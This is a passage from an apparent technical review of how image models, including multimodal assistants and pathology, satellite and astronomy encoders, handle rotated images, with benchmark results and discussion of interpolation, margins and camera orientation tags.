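Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, found a related weakness with objects that rotate between two views. The best of 12 models detected almost every rotation but did little better than chance at estimating how far the object had turned. When asked for an exact angle, the models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8 per cent of the time, and did so even without a picture. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal features did better than the models' own answers, so those features contained some information that the models did not use.

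Qiu and colleagues tested six assistants on naming objects and on recognising rotations. Each saw two pictures, the second of which could be the first turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. All six named the object in photographs correctly every time. When asked whether turning the first picture could produce the second, GPT-5.2 was right for 99.5 per cent of photographs, Gemini-2.5-Pro for 92.7 and Qwen3-VL-8B for 50.3. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" almost every time, which is correct for half the pairs.

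The perfect recognition scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the assistant saw the unrotated picture next to the rotated one and chose from only seven objects. It could have identified the object from the unrotated picture alone. Neither this test nor *RotBench* measures how often an assistant mislabels a photograph shown only in rotated form.

Some of the failures at judging rotation also come from how readily a model answers "yes". On handwritten Malayalam characters turned by 10 to 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 accepted only 34 per cent of true rotations. With two solved examples in the prompt, it accepted 85 per cent and still rejected 91 per cent of false ones. The same examples did not help Gemini-2.5-Pro. Newer models have replaced nearly all of these assistants, so the scores can help identify which kinds of error to test for, but they don't measure how well current models perform.

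### Tissue under the microscope

In pathology, it is always unwanted for a label to change when the image is rotated, because a tissue sample has no upright orientation. Pathology software now typically builds on specialised encoders for tissue images, and researchers have tested these encoders at quarter turns and at angles in between.

Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, rotated small square patches from kidney-cancer slides in steps of 15 degrees. For each patch, they found the ten others with the most similar embeddings and counted how many of the ten remained after rotation. PathDino was the most stable of the twelve encoders, keeping 8.5 of the ten neighbours on average across the angles, and Virchow was the least stable, keeping 5.3. Encoders trained on rotated patches were clearly more stable.

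Agreement was lowest at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Everyday photographs produced only two low points, because classification accuracy on them depends mainly on how far they are from upright. Tissue has no upright orientation, so its pattern repeats every 90 degrees, as expected from the square grid. Elphick and colleagues suspect that the corners cause this pattern, because their content changes when a patch turns. Interpolation blur would produce much the same pattern, and so would an encoder trained only on quarter turns. A circular mask would have ruled out the corners as the cause.

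Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, avoided these difficulties. They used only the eight versions of a patch that rearrange its pixels: four quarter turns and their mirror images. A simple classifier on top of each encoder labelled the stored patch, and then labelled it again from the average scores of all eight versions. The table shows how often the two labels agreed, in per cent:

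| Test set | Nine pathology encoders | Six general encoders |
|---|---|---|
| 31 tissue classes, many organs | 95.6 | 83.0 |
| Nine colorectal classes | 98.7 | 96.2 |
| The same, without colour standardisation | 97.2 | 93.1 |
| Two kinds of polyp | 96.5 | 92.7 |

On the hardest set, about one patch in 23 got a different label with the pathology encoders and one in six with the general ones. No resampling was involved, so these changes come from the models. The figures include reflections, so they do not isolate rotation. They may also understate how often a single rotation changes the label, since one differing version among eight rarely changes the average.

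Chen and colleagues found that embedding invariance does not explain the difference between pathology and general encoders. The average cosine similarity between the eight embeddings of a patch was 0.953 for pathology encoders and 0.942 for general ones. This similarity barely predicted which labels would change, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Whether a patch's label changes depends on how close its embedding is to the boundary between the two leading classes. Let m be the distance from the stored patch's embedding to that boundary, and s the standard deviation, in the direction across the boundary, of the embeddings of the patch's eight versions. If m is 3 and s is 1, the label is fairly safe. If m is 0.5 and s is still 1, some versions probably fall on the other side. The ratio m/s predicted label changes with a score of 0.954, and m alone scored 0.947.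 On the hardest set, the ratio was below 1 in absolute value for 9.9 per cent of patches with pathology encoders and 33.9 per cent with general ones. The pathology encoders separate the tissue classes more widely, so a movement of the same size crosses a boundary less often.

This also explains why the stability results of Elphick and colleagues are consistent with these results. Training on rotations can bring the embeddings closer together, but a classifier with wide margins may give the same labels without that training.

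For comparison, Chen and colleagues built a network with exact symmetry under all eight changes. Averaging over the versions left its mean accuracy unchanged, but accuracy on individual test sets changed by up to 0.2 points, and its embeddings had a similarity of about 0.999 instead of 1. Numerical rounding could cause these differences, as could strided layers that do not meet the condition of Edixhoven and colleagues.

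Averaging corrected 1.6 labels for every one it made wrong. It raised accuracy by 0.5 points for pathology encoders on the hardest set and 2.0 for general ones, but took eight times as much computation. Pathology encoders can get most of their gain with less computation if averaging is used only for the fifth of patches where the first prediction is uncertain. Differences in staining are a much bigger problem. Without colour standardisation, the pathology encoders lost 7.2 points of accuracy on the colorectal images.

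The changes also largely disappear in whole-slide diagnosis, which combines hundreds or thousands of patches. Across six encoders, averaging over the eight versions changed a slide-level score for lymph-node cancer by no more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pathology encoder, only about 0.1 per cent of patches would have changed label. These patches weighed heavily in the slide's score but were too few to alter it.

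*Equi-ViT* (2026) instead builds rotation symmetry into a vision transformer for pathology. After quarter turns, its patch features matched those of the original image more closely than an ordinary transformer's did, and its accuracy varied little with the rotation angle.

Skin lesions have no upright orientation either, and dermatology software also commonly averages over transformed copies of an image. Gandikota and colleagues included lesions in their 2022 tests of gradient-based canonicalisation, but did not test the large encoders discussed here.

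### Images from above and of the sky

*A Genealogy of Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (2025) explains that the same object appears at many angles in satellite images, with little or no change in meaning. Encoders trained on these images should therefore learn to ignore rotation, and some do.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, tested 2,000 aerial photographs of 30 kinds of scene. They rotated them by 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 degrees and reported the average, so four of the five angles involve interpolation. They also tested Gaussian blur on the same models, which gives a rough idea of each model's sensitivity to lost detail. Some accuracies, in per cent, were:

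| Encoder | Learned from | Clean | Rotated | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatMAE | Filling in hidden patches | 72.05 | 69.15 | 71.33 |
| Scale-MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 75.75 | 66.15 | 31.65 |
| RVSA | Filling in hidden patches | 84.60 | 76.88 | 53.53 |
| SatMAE++ | Filling in hidden patches | 91.35 | 85.49 | 48.23 |
| RemoteCLIP, large | Captions | 95.45 | 95.01 | 92.47 |
| GeoRSCLIP, large | Captions | 97.40 | 97.20 | 96.09 |

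The two encoders trained on captions lose less than half a point under rotation, so neither the new orientation nor the resampling harms them much. The causes of the other models' losses are less clear. Scale-MAE, RVSA and SatMAE++ lose 6 to 10 points, and resampling could explain part of this because they are very sensitive to blur, although the blur tested was mostly much stronger than the blur from interpolation. SatMAE is barely affected by blur, so its smaller loss probably has another cause, such as the orientation or the corners.

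RVSA lost nearly 8 points, which is surprising because its designers let its attention windows rotate so that it could handle objects at any angle. Another model, SATLAS, appears to lose 18 points, but its published accuracies under rotation and scaling are both 72.54 per cent, which may be a copying error.

A model that labels rotated scenes reliably may still have trouble finding objects in them. When Li and colleagues used the large GeoRSCLIP encoder in an object detector, rotation lowered its mean average precision from 69.8 to 62.7. A detector has to place a box around each ship or vehicle, whereas a scene label such as "harbour" can still be correct when a corner of the image is missing.

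Models appear more robust when tested only on quarter turns. *Component Pooling Trained Across Orientations for Few-Shot Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) rotated 1,000 aerial images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and found that all its models were almost invariant, including those trained without rotated views. Ordinary aerial images apparently vary enough in orientation to produce this near-invariance.

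Astronomers have an even stronger reason to want invariance because objects in the sky have no preferred orientation. *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (2026) describes a classifier that separates real changes in images from the Roman space telescope from false detections. The paper defines the embedding as an average over every angle from 0 to 360 degrees, but the software averages over only the four quarter turns, partly to avoid interpolation artefacts. The result is exactly invariant to quarter turns, but its behaviour at other angles depends on training.

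### Missing angles and real cameras

An accuracy curve can be flat even when there are many failures, because an average does not show how the errors are spread over the images. The sweeps in this section therefore cannot replace the grid attacks, which test each image at all angles.

They also leave gaps between the tested angles. Elphick and colleagues rotate in 15-degree steps, which move the midpoint of a patch's side by about 33 pixels from one test to the next. *REOBench* tests no rotations below 30 degrees, where most accidental camera tilts lie.

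Nearly all these studies rotated stored image files, but Tuggener and colleagues photographed seven prints turned by hand. Without angle correction, a ResNet-50 labelled 57 per cent of the 84 photographs correctly, close to its 54 per cent on software-rotated images. It recognised a bell only when the bell was upright, but misclassified a dog only between 150 and 240 degrees. Orientation alone therefore causes errors even without software rotation, although seven pictures are too few to measure how often.

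Quarter turns are also common outside the laboratory. Many cameras store a sideways photograph with a tag that records which way is up, and software that ignores the tag leaves the photograph sideways. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested models that work out camera positions from sets of 12 photographs, and found that a few rotated photographs in a set lowered every model's accuracy. It recommends applying the tag where there is one, and otherwise estimating the direction of gravity from the picture. Because the estimator missed most upside-down photographs, it also recommends a separate check for those.

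A 90-degree rotation leaves every pixel value intact, but it exchanges the width and height of a rectangular photograph. If the next program stretches or crops the picture to a fixed shape, it alters the content. *Which Way Is Up?* recommends padding instead. Most of its test rotations were made in software, so it measures the effect of a wrongly oriented file on a model more directly than the effect of a turned camera.
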